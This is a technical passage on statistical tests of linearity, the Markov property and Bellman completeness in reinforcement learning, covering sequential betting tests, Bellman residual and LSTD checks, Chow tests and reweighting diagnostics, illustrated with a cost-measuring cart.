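If readings k steps apart have correlation ρ^k, the mean of n readings has about the same variance as the mean of n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent readings. This smaller number is called the effective sample size. At ρ = 0.9, 1,000 readings count as about 53. An analyst who treats them as independent will underestimate the standard error by a factor of about 4.4, and a two-sided test of the mean at the 5% level will reject a true hypothesis about 65% of the time. Any calculation of how many readings are needed, for instance to detect curvature, should use the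 effective sample size. A common remedy is to divide the record into blocks much longer than the correlation lasts and treat the block averages as independent.

The correlation that matters is usually between the errors. The cart's successive positions are always close together, but this doesn't invalidate the standard errors of a line fitted to its costs if the sensor noise is independent. If the Markov property holds and the value function is correct, each temporal-difference error has an expected value of zero whatever happened before it, so these errors are uncorrelated even though the states are correlated. Li and colleagues rely on this property for their bootstrap.

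### Repeated looks

The cart runs every day, and its designers may want to check the records daily. A p-value threshold of 0.05 limits the probability of a false alarm to 5% when the data are analysed once, at a time chosen in advance. If the designers test all the data collected so far after each of ten equal batches of independent data, and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, the probability of a false alarm is about 19%. After 100 batches it is about 37%, and with no limit on the number of tests a false alarm is eventually certain. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this practice back to the 1940s and cites a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to something similar.

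Alternatively, the analyst can bet against the null hypothesis. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) uses the factor by which such a bet multiplies its stake as the measure of evidence. An e-value is the payoff of a bet that costs 1 and has an expected payoff of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The analyst reinvests the winnings at each step. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) states in a general form. For α = 0.05, the analyst can check the stake after every reading and reject the null hypothesis when the stake reaches 20.

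For example, suppose the designers predict the cart's costs with a particular line, and each residual (reading minus prediction) should be positive with probability 0.5. They start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.4 after a positive residual, and multiply it by 0.6 after a negative one. If the prediction is right, the expected multiplier is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1. If 70% of residuals are positive, the logarithm of the stake grows by 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082 per reading on average. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the stake takes about 36 readings to reach 20, when the designers reject the line.

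Multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6 are best when exactly 70% of residuals are positive. If only 60% are, the stake slowly shrinks on average, and the test may never reject. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, it would reject after about 150 readings. An analyst who doesn't know what share of residuals will be positive can divide the initial stake among several bets, including some on negative residuals, and reject when the total reaches 20.

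This test's null hypothesis also covers only one particular line. If the designers estimated that line from earlier data, its slope will be slightly wrong, and a long enough record could lead to rejection even though the true cost is linear. To test linearity in general, they can use Ramdas and colleagues' approach, betting against every line in parallel and counting only the smallest of the resulting stakes. The readings need not be independent, but the chance of a positive residual must be one half given everything that came before, so correlated sensor noise would still invalidate the bet.

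Researchers have recently applied these methods to reinforcement learning. Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, test whether an MDP is linear by comparing the observed transition frequencies with the best-fitting linear model after every step. They ran the test on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, and rejected linearity for sets of three, five and seven features, soonest with three. However, their policy chose actions at random, and they grouped positions and speeds into an 8 × 8 grid. Such grouping can break the Markov property, so nonlinearity may not be the only cause of the rejections. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses a related test to check an assumed set of transition probabilities while the agent acts. Bonnerjee and Ramdas (2026), in *A general recipe for data-adaptive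 anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms*, derive the first data-dependent error bounds for temporal-difference learning and Q-learning that remain valid whenever the analyst stops.

### Feedback from the policy to the data

A cautious agent tends to avoid places where costs were unexpectedly high, which can bias the records. Suppose the cart takes one reading at position 4. If the reading is above the true cost, the cart never returns, so the error is never corrected. If it is below, the cart takes a second reading and averages the two, which reduces the error on average. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the recorded cost at position 4 is too high by about 0.1 on average. That is as large as the real curve's departure from each of the three linear equations for positions 0 to 4, so this bias alone could make a straight cost line look bent.

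When a policy avoids some states, it also removes evidence of real violations there. Sethi and colleagues show that, for small α, the expected time to reject is at least about ln(1/α)/D. D measures how far the true transitions are from the closest ones the null hypothesis allows, averaged over states and weighted by how often the policy visits them. If the whole discrepancy is in one state and the policy cuts its visits there from 10% of the time to 1%, detection takes about ten times as long. If the visits stop, the test can no longer detect the violation. Similarly, if the cart's range shrinks from 0–4 to 0–2, its cost curve departs from a straight line by only a quarter as much.

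The sequential betting test keeps its false-alarm guarantee when the policy reacts to earlier readings, because each bet concerns only the next residual, but it can't recover evidence that the agent no longer collects. The simplest remedy is to keep the policy fixed while collecting test data. If the policy has to change, the analyst should log each version and when it took effect, and report how many readings came from each part of the visited region.

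### Running several tests

An analyst who checks the Markov property, stationarity and several structural assumptions may run ten or more tests. For ten independent tests whose null hypotheses are all true, the probability of at least one rejection at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction uses a level of 0.05/10 = 0.005 for each test, which keeps that probability at or below 5% even if the tests are dependent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Mysore used across the 16 combinations, is less strict and limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. Forward-Backward Learning needs no correction for its 100 function pairs and nine gaps because its threshold already applies to the largest result.

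Corrections like these reduce false alarms but also make real violations harder to detect. When a non-rejection counts in favour of safety, a stricter threshold makes the test easier to pass, so a safety argument should report the uncorrected p-values as well. Equivalence tests, by contrast, reject only when there is evidence that a deviation is small. To claim that all ten deviations are small, the analyst needs all ten tests to reject, so testing each at the 0.05 level keeps the probability of a false overall claim at or below 5%. This holds only if the analyst chose the ten tests beforehand and reports all of them.

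## Bellman residual tests of a linear value function

Most tests of a linear value function check the Bellman equation on recorded transitions. Let V̂ be the agent's estimated value function. Each recorded transition gives a temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

which compares the prediction at s with the reward plus the discounted prediction one step later. The Bellman residual is the expected value of δ at a given state and action. (For a function of the state alone, such as V̂, the expectation also runs over the actions that the policy might choose there.) If V̂ is the true value function of the agent's policy, the residual is zero at every visited state.

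The obvious test is to square the errors on held-out data, average them and check that the result is small. Steier gives an algorithm of this kind for linear value functions:

1. Collect episodes under a random or diverse policy, and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Work backwards from the last step of the task. At each step, fit a linear function to the reward plus the largest fitted value at the next state, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights).
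3. On the held-out set, compute the mean squared error for each step.
4. Pass the features if every one of these means is at most ε², where ε is a tolerance chosen by the analyst.

An analyst with only on-policy records can adapt the algorithm by replacing the largest fitted value with the value of the action the policy takes. The adapted test can still reject a correct value function and accept a badly wrong one.

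### Noise counts as error

Suppose a task lasts one step and gives a reward of 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin toss. The correct value is 0.5, so every error is 0.5 or −0.5 and every squared error is 0.25. With ε = 0.1 the threshold is 0.01, so the correct value function fails the test no matter how many tosses the analyst records.

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, give the general relation. With unlimited data,

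mean of δ² = mean squared Bellman residual + mean variance of r + γV̂(s′) given s and a.

Only the first term measures how well V̂ satisfies the Bellman equation. The second is zero in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one it can be much larger than the first. The cart's sensor noise also has a variance of 0.25. Fitting a straight line to its costs between 0 and 4 raises the mean squared error from 0.25 to only about 0.2536. A correct model would give about the same error if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.504 rather than 0.5, so subtracting an assumed noise variance isn't practical.

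The noise can also vary from step to step, so errors can grow towards the early steps of a task even when Bellman completeness holds. Steier reads this pattern as a sign that completeness fails. Suppose completeness holds and a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, which happens with probability 0.1 after each step. Even with the correct values, the mean squared error for working machines is 0.09 with two steps left and about 3.4 with ten, because a breakdown loses more reward when more steps remain.

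If the analyst had two independent outcomes from the same state and action, they could multiply the two errors, δ₁ and δ₂, instead of squaring one. The expected value of δ₁δ₂ is the squared residual, because the noise in one error is independent of the noise in the other. In the coin example, the product of the errors from two tosses averages to zero, as it should. Researchers call the need for a second outcome the double sampling problem. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) explains that this problem has long discouraged people from training on the Bellman residual without a simulator, which can return to the same state as often as needed. The cart's log has one outcome per visit, and if position is continuous, the cart may never stop at exactly the same point twice. With only a few possible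 states, the analyst can pair visits to the same state from different episodes.

If the features don't identify the state, even unlimited data may leave the mean squared residual undetermined. Patterson and colleagues credit this result to Sutton and Barto's textbook, which compares two processes:

- In the two-state process, A leads to B with reward 0. From B, a fair coin decides between returning to A with reward 1 and staying at B with reward −1.
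- In the three-state process, the features show two different states, B₁ and B₂, simply as "B". A leads to B₁ or B₂ with equal probability and reward 0. B₁ always leads to A with reward 1. B₂ leads to B₁ or B₂ with equal probability and reward −1.

Both processes produce the same records, in which a single A with reward 0 comes before a run of Bs. Each B has a reward of −1 except the last, which has a reward of 1, and a run of length k has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Let V̂ be zero everywhere. In the two-state process every residual is zero. In the three-state process the residual is 1 at B₁ and −1 at B₂, and the process spends a third of its time in each state, so the mean squared residual is 2/3. Someone who sees only the features can't tell the two processes apart, even with a Markov test on those features.

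Patterson and colleagues propose measuring only the part of the residual that a function of the observed features can predict. Here that part is zero in both processes, because the residuals at B₁ and B₂ average to zero among the observed Bs. Data can determine this part, but it can be zero even when the residuals at individual states are not.

### Small residuals, large value errors

Even without noise, the size of the residual would not be a good measure of accuracy. If γ = 0.99 and V̂ is too high by 1 at every state, the prediction for the current state is too high by 1 and the discounted prediction for the next state by 0.99, so the residual is only −0.01. An estimate that is too high by 10 everywhere has a residual of −0.1, and in a deterministic environment it would just pass the threshold of 0.01 for the squared error.

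Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, derive the general relation. Let Δ(s) = V̂(s) − V^π(s) be the value error. With the sign convention used here, the residual at s is

γE[Δ(s′) | s] − Δ(s).

Value errors mostly cancel in the Bellman residual when they are similar at neighbouring states. If their signs are random, the residuals are much larger for an equally accurate value function. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the average size of the residual under the policy is C, the average size of the value error is between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and C = 1, that range is about 0.5 to 100.

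They tested this on simulated robots, where the physics and the policy were deterministic, so each temporal-difference error equalled the Bellman residual. In one experiment, they recorded 1,000 steps of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, under the policy of interest and fitted value functions in three ways. Bellman residual minimization chooses the function with the smallest squared temporal-difference errors. Fitted Q-evaluation repeatedly fits a function to the reward plus the previous fit's discounted prediction. Monte Carlo regression fits a function to the observed returns, the discounted sums of later rewards.

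| Method | Mean size of residual | Mean size of value error |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimization | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Monte Carlo regression | 2.76 | 2.75 |

Ranking these functions by their residuals would have put them in exactly the wrong order. The ranking was also unreliable with a million on-policy transitions. For the four-legged Ant robot, residual minimization had a lower mean squared residual than fitted Q-evaluation (2.54 against 37.95) but a higher value error (0.16 against 0.11, as a fraction of the average true value). With on-policy data, however, residuals and value errors were strongly correlated among functions trained by the same method. The residual may therefore help to compare successive versions of one model, but it is a poor basis for an absolute threshold.

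Missing transitions can make the Bellman residual zero even when the value estimate is wrong. In an example from the same paper, state s₀ leads to s₁ and every reward is zero, but the data contain only the step from s₀ to s₁. Setting V̂(s₀) = C and V̂(s₁) = C/γ gives a residual of zero at s₀ for any C, although the true value is zero. On-policy data can have the same problem if recording stops too early. If the operators always switch off the logger when the cart reaches position 4, for example, nothing in the log constrains the value there, and an error at 4 can offset errors at earlier positions.

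If the record is complete, the signed errors contain the information that their sizes lose. Fujimoto and colleagues prove a result equivalent to

V^π(s) − V̂(s) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … | s₀ = s].

A residual of −0.01 at every step adds up to −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, which is the offset. The analyst can detect the offset by averaging the errors without squaring them, but the average is a noisy estimate of a small number. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs about 20,000 transitions to detect an average of −0.01 with 80% power.

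### Averaging errors against test functions

The plain average detects a constant offset but misses errors that cancel across states. A sounder test multiplies the errors by several test functions of the state before averaging. If V^π is linear, the right weights make all of these averages zero in expectation for any test functions.

Suppose there are d features φ(s) and the analyst has chosen q test functions z(s), with q greater than d. For a vector of weights θ, the error at time t is

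δ_t(θ) = r_t − (φ(s_t) − γφ(s_{t+1})) · θ.

This looks like an ordinary regression of the reward on φ(s_t) − γφ(s_{t+1}). But the next state appears in the regressor and its randomness is also part of the error, so ordinary least squares is generally biased in a random environment. The test functions solve this problem by serving as Sargan's instrumental variables, and Hansen's method then gives a test:

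1. Compute the average m(θ) = (1/n) Σ z(s_t) δ_t(θ), a vector with q entries.
2. Using preliminary weights, estimate the covariance matrix of the products, S = (1/n) Σ δ_t² z(s_t)z(s_t)ᵀ.
3. Find the weights that minimize J(θ) = n · m(θ)ᵀ S⁻¹ m(θ).
4. Compare the minimum with a chi-squared distribution with q − d degrees of freedom. At the 0.05 level, the analyst rejects linearity above 3.84 for one degree of freedom and above 5.99 for two.

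Noise no longer inflates the false rejection rate, because S accounts for its size. In the coin example, with V̂ fixed at 0.5, the errors average to about zero and S is about 0.25, so the test rejects at the intended rate.

The formula for S has no terms linking different times, even though the cart's successive positions are close together. If the Markov property holds and the value function is correct, the temporal-difference error δ_t has an expected value of zero whatever happened up to the agent's arrival at s_t. Since z(s_t) is fixed by then, the products z(s_t)δ_t are uncorrelated over time, and the analyst doesn't need to reduce the sample size to account for correlation between positions. This argument fails if the recorded state leaves out something relevant or if the sensor noise is correlated over time.

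The test can detect a violation only if the violation is correlated with some combination of the test functions. When γ = 0, the value of a position is its expected reward, so if the cart's features are (1, x) and its test functions are (1, x, x²), the procedure is essentially the earlier test for an added x² term, which had only about 22% power with 100 readings. More test functions cover more kinds of violation, but each one adds noise to J, and S becomes hard to estimate when q is large relative to n. The analyst should choose the functions beforehand, with the most plausible violations in mind.

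The procedure re-estimates θ from the test data, so it tests whether *any* linear function fits. To test one particular V̂ from earlier data, the analyst keeps its weights fixed and uses q degrees of freedom. Like the bet against one particular line, that test will eventually reject almost any fitted function.

Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same averages to build a confidence set. It contains each candidate function whose errors satisfy

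|average of f(s, a)δ| / √(average of f(s, a)² + λ) ≤ √(ρ/n)

for every test function f. Dividing by the size of f puts all the functions on the same scale, and the small constant λ limits the influence of functions that are almost zero on the recorded data. When the candidates and test functions are finite in number, ρ grows with the logarithms of both numbers, so many functions are affordable. If no candidate qualifies, the data count against the whole class. The basic guarantee assumes independently drawn transitions, which a single long log doesn't provide.

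Zanette and Wainwright also distinguish strong realizability, which requires a candidate that satisfies the Bellman equation at every state and action, from a weak version. The weak version requires only a candidate that satisfies the equation on average against each test function and predicts the policy's starting value correctly. A class that has only the weak property can pass the chi-squared test. A pass also cannot show that the class contains the true value function, since Jiang has proved that realizability cannot be verified from this kind of data.

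### A chain of three states

An estimate can be wrong even when its errors balance exactly, as a small example shows. An agent moves from A to B to C, and then the task ends. The rewards on leaving the three states are 1, 1 and 2, with no discounting, so the true values are 4, 3 and 2. The single feature is 3 at A, 2 at B, 1 at C and 0 at the end, so a linear value function predicts 3θ, 2θ and θ for the three states. No θ gives 4, 3 and 2, so the linearity assumption is false.

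Least-squares temporal-difference learning, or LSTD, chooses the weights that make the errors average to zero against the features themselves. The errors at A, B and C are 1 − θ, 1 − θ and 2 − θ, so it solves

3(1 − θ) + 2(1 − θ) + 1(2 − θ) = 7 − 6θ = 0,

which gives θ = 7/6.

| State | Feature | Reward | True value | LSTD prediction | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.50 | −1/6 |
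| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 | −1/6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.17 | 5/6 |

The errors average to zero against the feature even though the error at C is 5/6. This would happen for almost any rewards, because LSTD solves one equation for one weight. When q = d, there are no degrees of freedom left for a test. The mean squared projected Bellman error, which many algorithms minimize, measures only the part of the residual that the features can represent, and this part is always zero at the LSTD solution. A projected error of zero therefore shows that the solver worked, but it is no evidence that the value function is linear.

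Adding a constant test function requires the errors to also satisfy 4 − 3θ = 0, which gives θ = 4/3 and conflicts with 7/6. Because the feature falls by 1 at each step, linearity implies that all three expected rewards equal θ, but the reward at C is clearly different. If each reward had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the chi-squared test would need roughly 20 episodes to reach 80% power.

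Another way to estimate θ is to regress the observed returns on the feature:

θ = (3 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 2) / (3² + 2² + 1²) = 20/14 = 10/7.

If values were linear, both estimates would approach the same θ as the data grew. Here they are 7/6 and 10/7, and more data will not make them equal. The difference between the estimates can therefore be used to test linearity. Its standard error has to account for both estimates coming from the same records. One way to do this is to resample whole episodes many times and measure how much the difference varies.

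This comparison is a moment test. A return minus the predicted value equals the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors from that state onward. Regression on returns therefore makes these errors average to zero when each is weighted by the discounted sum of the features seen so far. In the chain, those sums are 3 at A, 3 + 2 = 5 at B and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 at C. The equation 3(1 − θ) + 5(1 − θ) + 6(2 − θ) = 0 again gives θ = 10/7. The analyst can add these d running sums to the d features as test functions and use the chi-squared test with d degrees of freedom.

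Returns are also noisier than single-step errors, and estimating them in a task without a natural end requires long records. With γ = 0.99, a reward 460 steps ahead still has a weight of about 1%. A missing state variable can also make the two estimates disagree, because temporal-difference learning relies on the Markov property and regression on returns does not. The analyst should therefore test that property first.

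LSTD and regression on returns can agree even when the value function isn't linear. If the chain's rewards were 1.7, −0.5 and 1.9, both would give θ = 1, but the residual at B would be −1.5 and the predicted value there would be 2 instead of 1.4. A constant test function would hardly help, since the three residuals add up to only 0.1. A test function equal to 1 at B and 0 elsewhere would detect the error easily. With so few states, the analyst can use one such function per state. The test then has 3 − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, the same as the number of equations that linearity imposes on the three values.

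### Checking completeness

Fitted Q-evaluation and similar methods usually need Bellman completeness for their guarantees. It sounds impossible to check, since the condition covers infinitely many linear functions. For a fixed policy it reduces to a short list. Applying the Bellman equation to the function φ · θ gives

E[r | s] + γ(θ₁E[φ₁(s′) | s] + … + θ_dE[φ_d(s′) | s]).

If this is linear in φ(s) for every θ, then setting θ = 0 shows that the mean reward is linear. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 shows that the expected next value of that feature is linear too. Conversely, if the mean reward and all d expected next features are linear, so is every linear combination of them. The analyst therefore needs d + 1 regression tests, one for the reward and one for each feature. With k visited states whose features have rank r, there are (d + 1)(k − r) equations to check. Double sampling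 is not a problem because the rewards and next features are recorded and don't depend on an estimated value function.

Realizability can hold when completeness fails. If the original chain has a second feature equal to 1 at A, B and C and 0 at the end, the true values 4, 3 and 2 are exactly linear, with both weights equal to 1, and LSTD finds those weights. But the mean rewards 1, 1 and 2 are not a linear combination of (3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so the class is not complete. A failed completeness check is a reason to doubt methods that need completeness, but it doesn't show that the value function is nonlinear.

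The cart's cautious policy can break completeness. Suppose it steps one metre to the right from positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and steps back to 3 from position 4. The next positions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, which are not linear in the current position, so long-run costs would not be linear even if the cost of each position were. With a cost of exactly x and γ = 0.9, the expected discounted cost rises by about 1.47 between starting positions 2 and 3, but by only about 0.53 between 3 and 4. This nonlinearity comes from the policy, so rejecting linear values here is not evidence against linear costs. If the safety argument relies on linear costs, the analyst should test the costs themselves.

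The shortcut of checking features one at a time fails for the maximizing operator, which assumes that the agent takes the best action at the next state. This operator acts on functions of state and action, and uses the maximum of φ(s′, a′) · θ over the actions a′ as the value of the next state. That maximum is generally not linear in θ, so a result that holds for each feature may not hold for their combinations.

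Suppose two state-action pairs have the same features and the same reward. The first leads to a state where the two available actions have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second leads to a state where both actions have features (1, 1). For θ = (1, 0) and θ = (0, 1), the largest next value is 1 in both cases, so both checks pass. For θ = (1, 1), the largest next value is 1 after the first pair and 2 after the second. No linear function can match both results, because the two pairs have the same features. Steier's algorithm uses the maximizing operator and checks only the one function it fits at each step, so even without noise, a pass would not establish completeness for the whole class.

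### Estimating the residual by regression

Sometimes the analyst wants to know how large the residual is, for example to compare several value functions. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, set out conditions under which this is possible. In a deterministic environment, the mean squared temporal-difference error is enough. In a random one, an extra regression has to separate the residual from the noise. Their method, Identifiable Bellman Error Selection, works as follows for each candidate value function:

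1. Compute its temporal-difference errors δ on the training data.
2. Fit several models, such as neural networks of different sizes, that predict δ from the state and action.
3. Keep the model g that predicts δ best on separate validation data.
4. Estimate the mean squared residual as the average of 2gδ − g² over the training data.

If B is the true residual at some state and action, and g is a fixed prediction of it, the expected value of 2gδ − g² there is

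2gB − g² = B² − (g − B)².

The estimate is correct when g = B. In the coin example, the best prediction of the error is zero, so the method gives 0 instead of 0.25. Any mistake in g lowers the expected estimate on fresh data, so an estimate near zero may mean that V̂ is accurate or that the regression couldn't represent V̂'s errors. On the training data, overfitting raises the estimate. Liu and colleagues found that a network with 32 hidden units performed poorly on randomized versions of two control tasks, even with large samples.

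Zitovsky and colleagues had used regression similarly, but to predict r + γ max V̂ at the next state rather than the error itself. Liu and colleagues found their own version more efficient with small samples, probably because errors close to zero are easier to predict. Both papers use the maximizing operator because they aim to choose a good policy. An analyst evaluating the agent's own policy can use that policy's action instead of the maximizing one.

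Choosing a policy by its estimated residual requires more than an accurate estimate. Liu and colleagues need a constant C such that no candidate policy, and no optimal policy, visits any state and action more than C times as often as the data do. They also need at least one candidate whose mean squared residual is at most a small number ε_sub. If the estimation error is ε_est, the chosen policy's total reward over H steps is then, with high probability, within

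2H√(C(ε_sub + ε_est))

of the best candidate's. More data reduce ε_est but not ε_sub. With H = 30, C = 4 and a total error of 0.01, the bound is 12, which is of little use if each reward is at most 1 and the total can't exceed 30.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on data from the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, where neither it nor fitted Q-evaluation consistently beat choosing a policy at random. When all the Breakout candidates came from early in training, the method tended to pick the least-trained ones. They suggest that no candidate was close to optimal, and that the least-trained functions had small residuals because their predicted values were small.

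On-policy data satisfy the coverage condition with C = 1 for the agent's own policy. The cart's data contain no visits beyond position 4, so no finite C exists for a policy that goes there. If the best policy goes beyond position 4, the guarantee doesn't apply, even when all the candidates being compared stay below position 4.

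## Comparing one visited region with another

If a structural assumption holds everywhere, it holds in each part of the visited region, so estimates from different parts should agree apart from noise. For example, a straight cost line has one slope, so estimating it from positions 0 to 2 and again from 2 to 4 should give about the same number. If the cost curve bends, the estimate depends on where the cart took its readings. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that this dependence arises only when the linear model is wrong.

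When the cart's readings are spread evenly between positions a and b, the best-fitting line has slope 1 + 0.05(a + b). For the range from 0 to 4, the slope is 1.1 on the inner half, 1.3 on the outer half and 1.2 on the whole range. As before, the line for the whole range underestimates the cost at position 10 by 3.1. The cart can detect a sign of that error without leaving its usual range, because the slopes of the two halves differ by 0.2.

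### Fitting each half separately

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, gave the standard test. With N readings and k coefficients, it works as follows:

1. Fit one line to all the readings, and let S be the sum of its squared residuals.
2. Fit a separate line to each half, and let S₁ and S₂ be their sums of squared residuals.
3. Compute F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(N − 2k)].
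4. Compare F with an F-distribution with k and N − 2k degrees of freedom. For the cart, k = 2, and with 200 readings the analyst rejects at the 0.05 level if F is above about 3.04.

This tests the intercept and the slope together, so it can also detect a cost that jumps at position 2 and then continues at the same slope. If a steady bend is the main concern, comparing only the slopes gives more power. The standard error of a slope is σ/(s√n), where σ is the noise standard deviation, n the number of readings and s the standard deviation of their positions. Each half is 2 metres wide, so s is about 0.58. With 100 readings per half, the standard error is about 0.087 for each slope and about 0.122 for the difference between them.

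| Readings per half | Standard error of the difference | True difference in standard errors | Power at the two-sided 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 294 | 0.071 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 400 | 0.061 | 3.3 | 90% |

More generally, if the cost contains a term βx² and each half is w metres wide, the slopes differ by 2βw. For 80% power, the number of readings needed in each half is about

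n = 47σ²/(β²w⁴).

The test needs many more readings when a cautious policy visits a narrower region, because the number required is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the region's width. If the policy kept the cart between 0 and 2 metres, each half would be 1 metre wide and the test would need about 4,700 readings per half, 16 times as many as for halves twice as wide. This count assumes independent readings, so an analyst with correlated noise should use the effective sample size.

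Chow's full test needs about 360 readings per half, or 720 in total, for the same power, because it also tests for a jump. The earlier test for an added x² term needs about 550 in total, slightly fewer than the 588 for the slope comparison. The x² test is the better choice if the analyst is confident that any bend is steady. Comparing regions is more useful when the analyst has no particular curve in mind.

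Chow's test assumes equal noise in both halves. If the sensor is noisier further out, the analyst can estimate a separate standard error for each half. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) recommends standard errors that remain valid in large samples even when the noise is uneven or the linear model is wrong. The analyst can get these by resampling the readings, keeping each position paired with its cost, and refitting the line each time.

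The same comparison works for a linear value function. The analyst uses LSTD to estimate the weights separately for each half, from the transitions that start there. This amounts to a temporal-difference test with test functions that are zero outside one half.

### Reweighting the records

The analyst can also weight some observations more than others, rather than split the data, and check whether the coefficients change. The econometrician Halbert White described such a test for least squares in 1980. In *Models as Approximations II* (2016), Buja, Berk and colleagues extend the idea to other kinds of regression. They call an estimated quantity well-specified if its population value does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. A least-squares slope meets this condition exactly when the mean response is linear.

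Their diagnostic for one input variable has four steps:

1. Find the nine deciles of the variable, the values that divide its readings into ten equal groups.
2. For each decile, weight the readings by a bell-shaped curve centred there, with a standard deviation equal to the variable's own.
3. Refit the regression with these weights and record the coefficient.
4. Plot the nine coefficients, and repeat the whole procedure on resampled data to see how much of their movement could be noise.

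For the cart, the deciles run from 0.4 to 3.6, and with unlimited data the slope would rise steadily from about 1.14 at the first decile to 1.26 at the last. These slopes differ less than the 1.1 and 1.3 from separate fits because each weighted fit still uses readings from the whole range. However, the plot shows where the slope changes, which a single split can't.

Buja and colleagues applied the diagnostic to counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient for a tract's percentage of minority residents was negative at low percentages and positive at high ones, so a single slope would have hidden this change of sign. The coefficient for the percentage of industrial land was the most stable but was not statistically significant.

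With several state variables, the analyst can weight the data by one variable and check whether the coefficient of another changes. If the slope of cost with respect to position changes when fast readings get more weight, the effect of position depends on speed, and a model that adds the two effects is wrong. *maars* (2021), a package for the statistical language R, draws both kinds of plot.

The weights may depend on the state but not on the cost, because giving less weight to unusually high cost readings changes the fitted line even if the true cost is linear. Buja and colleagues show that ridge regression can also give coefficients that depend on the input distribution when the response is exactly linear. Ordinary least squares avoids this false sign of nonlinearity.

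Coefficients that change with the weights are evidence against linearity, but stable coefficients do not establish it, since a curve can bend in ways that the chosen weights average out. Buja and colleagues also assume independent observations. Readings within an episode may not be independent, so for a log of many episodes, the analyst should resample whole episodes rather than single readings.

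Some checks that involve weights don't test the model. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) discusses checks of whether a survey estimate's implicit weights make the sample resemble the target population. For ordinary least squares, these weights depend only on the inputs, so these checks cannot detect a wrong model of the response. Similarly, a plot of how evenly the cart covered its range is useful but doesn't show whether cost is linear.

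### Predicting the outer region from the inner one

The third procedure fits the model on the inner half and predicts the costs on the outer half. It works with models whose coefficients have no clear meaning, such as neural networks, and it measures errors in units of cost. With unlimited data, the line fitted to the cart's inner half is 1.1x − 0.03. It predicts a cost of 4.37 at position 4, where the true cost is 4.8.

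When the outer half has only a few readings, the analyst can compare each one with a prediction interval. With 100 inner readings, a single reading at position 4 typically differs from a correct prediction by about 0.57, so it would rarely reveal an error of 0.43. Chow's paper also covers tests of whether several new observations fit an earlier regression. But with many outer readings, a test that allows each reading its own deviation has very little power to detect a steady bend.

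Averaging the prediction errors makes a bend easier to detect. The errors average 0.2 over the outer half, but with 100 readings per half the standard error of this average is 0.19, because a small error in the inner slope has a larger effect on predictions farther out. Reaching 80% power takes about 690 readings per half, compared with 294 for the slope comparison. For an analyst with a linear model, comparing slopes is therefore the better way to detect a bend, and the prediction errors are useful for showing how much it matters.

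Holding out random readings is much easier than holding out a region, but it tests only how well the model fills gaps between readings, because the held-out points come from the same positions as the training points. For the cart, a straight line adds only about 0.004 to the mean squared error on such points. If the line is fitted to the inner half and tested on the outer half, it adds about 0.054, 15 times as much.

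Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, notes that machine learning researchers usually say a model "generalizes" if it does well on new inputs that resemble the training data. Rowan argues that in engineering the word should mean accuracy outside the training region. A report that a cost model "generalized to held-out data" could mean either, but only accuracy outside the training region is relevant to position 10.

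A model that predicts better on inputs similar to its training data can predict worse on inputs further away. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a periodic function of two variables from sines and cosines of those variables. When the frequency of these features was 10% too low, the average error on new points within the training range was 0.004, compared with 0.008 at the correct frequency. One period further out, the error was 0.258 with the wrong frequency and still 0.008 with the correct one.

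They found a similar pattern in astronomical data. They fitted models that predict a planet's orbital period from its distance and its star's mass, using 1,881 planets that orbit within 0.5 astronomical units of their stars (half the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and tested them on 481 planets further out. A linear regression on the logarithms, which is the form of Kepler's third law, had an average error of 4.2% on the inner planets and 3.8% on the outer ones. A neural network given the same logarithms had errors of 4.4% and 60.9%. The regression's advantage was clear only on the outer planets.

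### Choosing the regions

The analyst may look at the positions before choosing the split but should not look at the costs, because trying nine splits and reporting the most significant amounts to running nine tests. If no split is obvious, the analyst can apply the Bonferroni correction to all nine, or simulate readings from the fitted line to learn how large the biggest of the nine statistics would be by chance.

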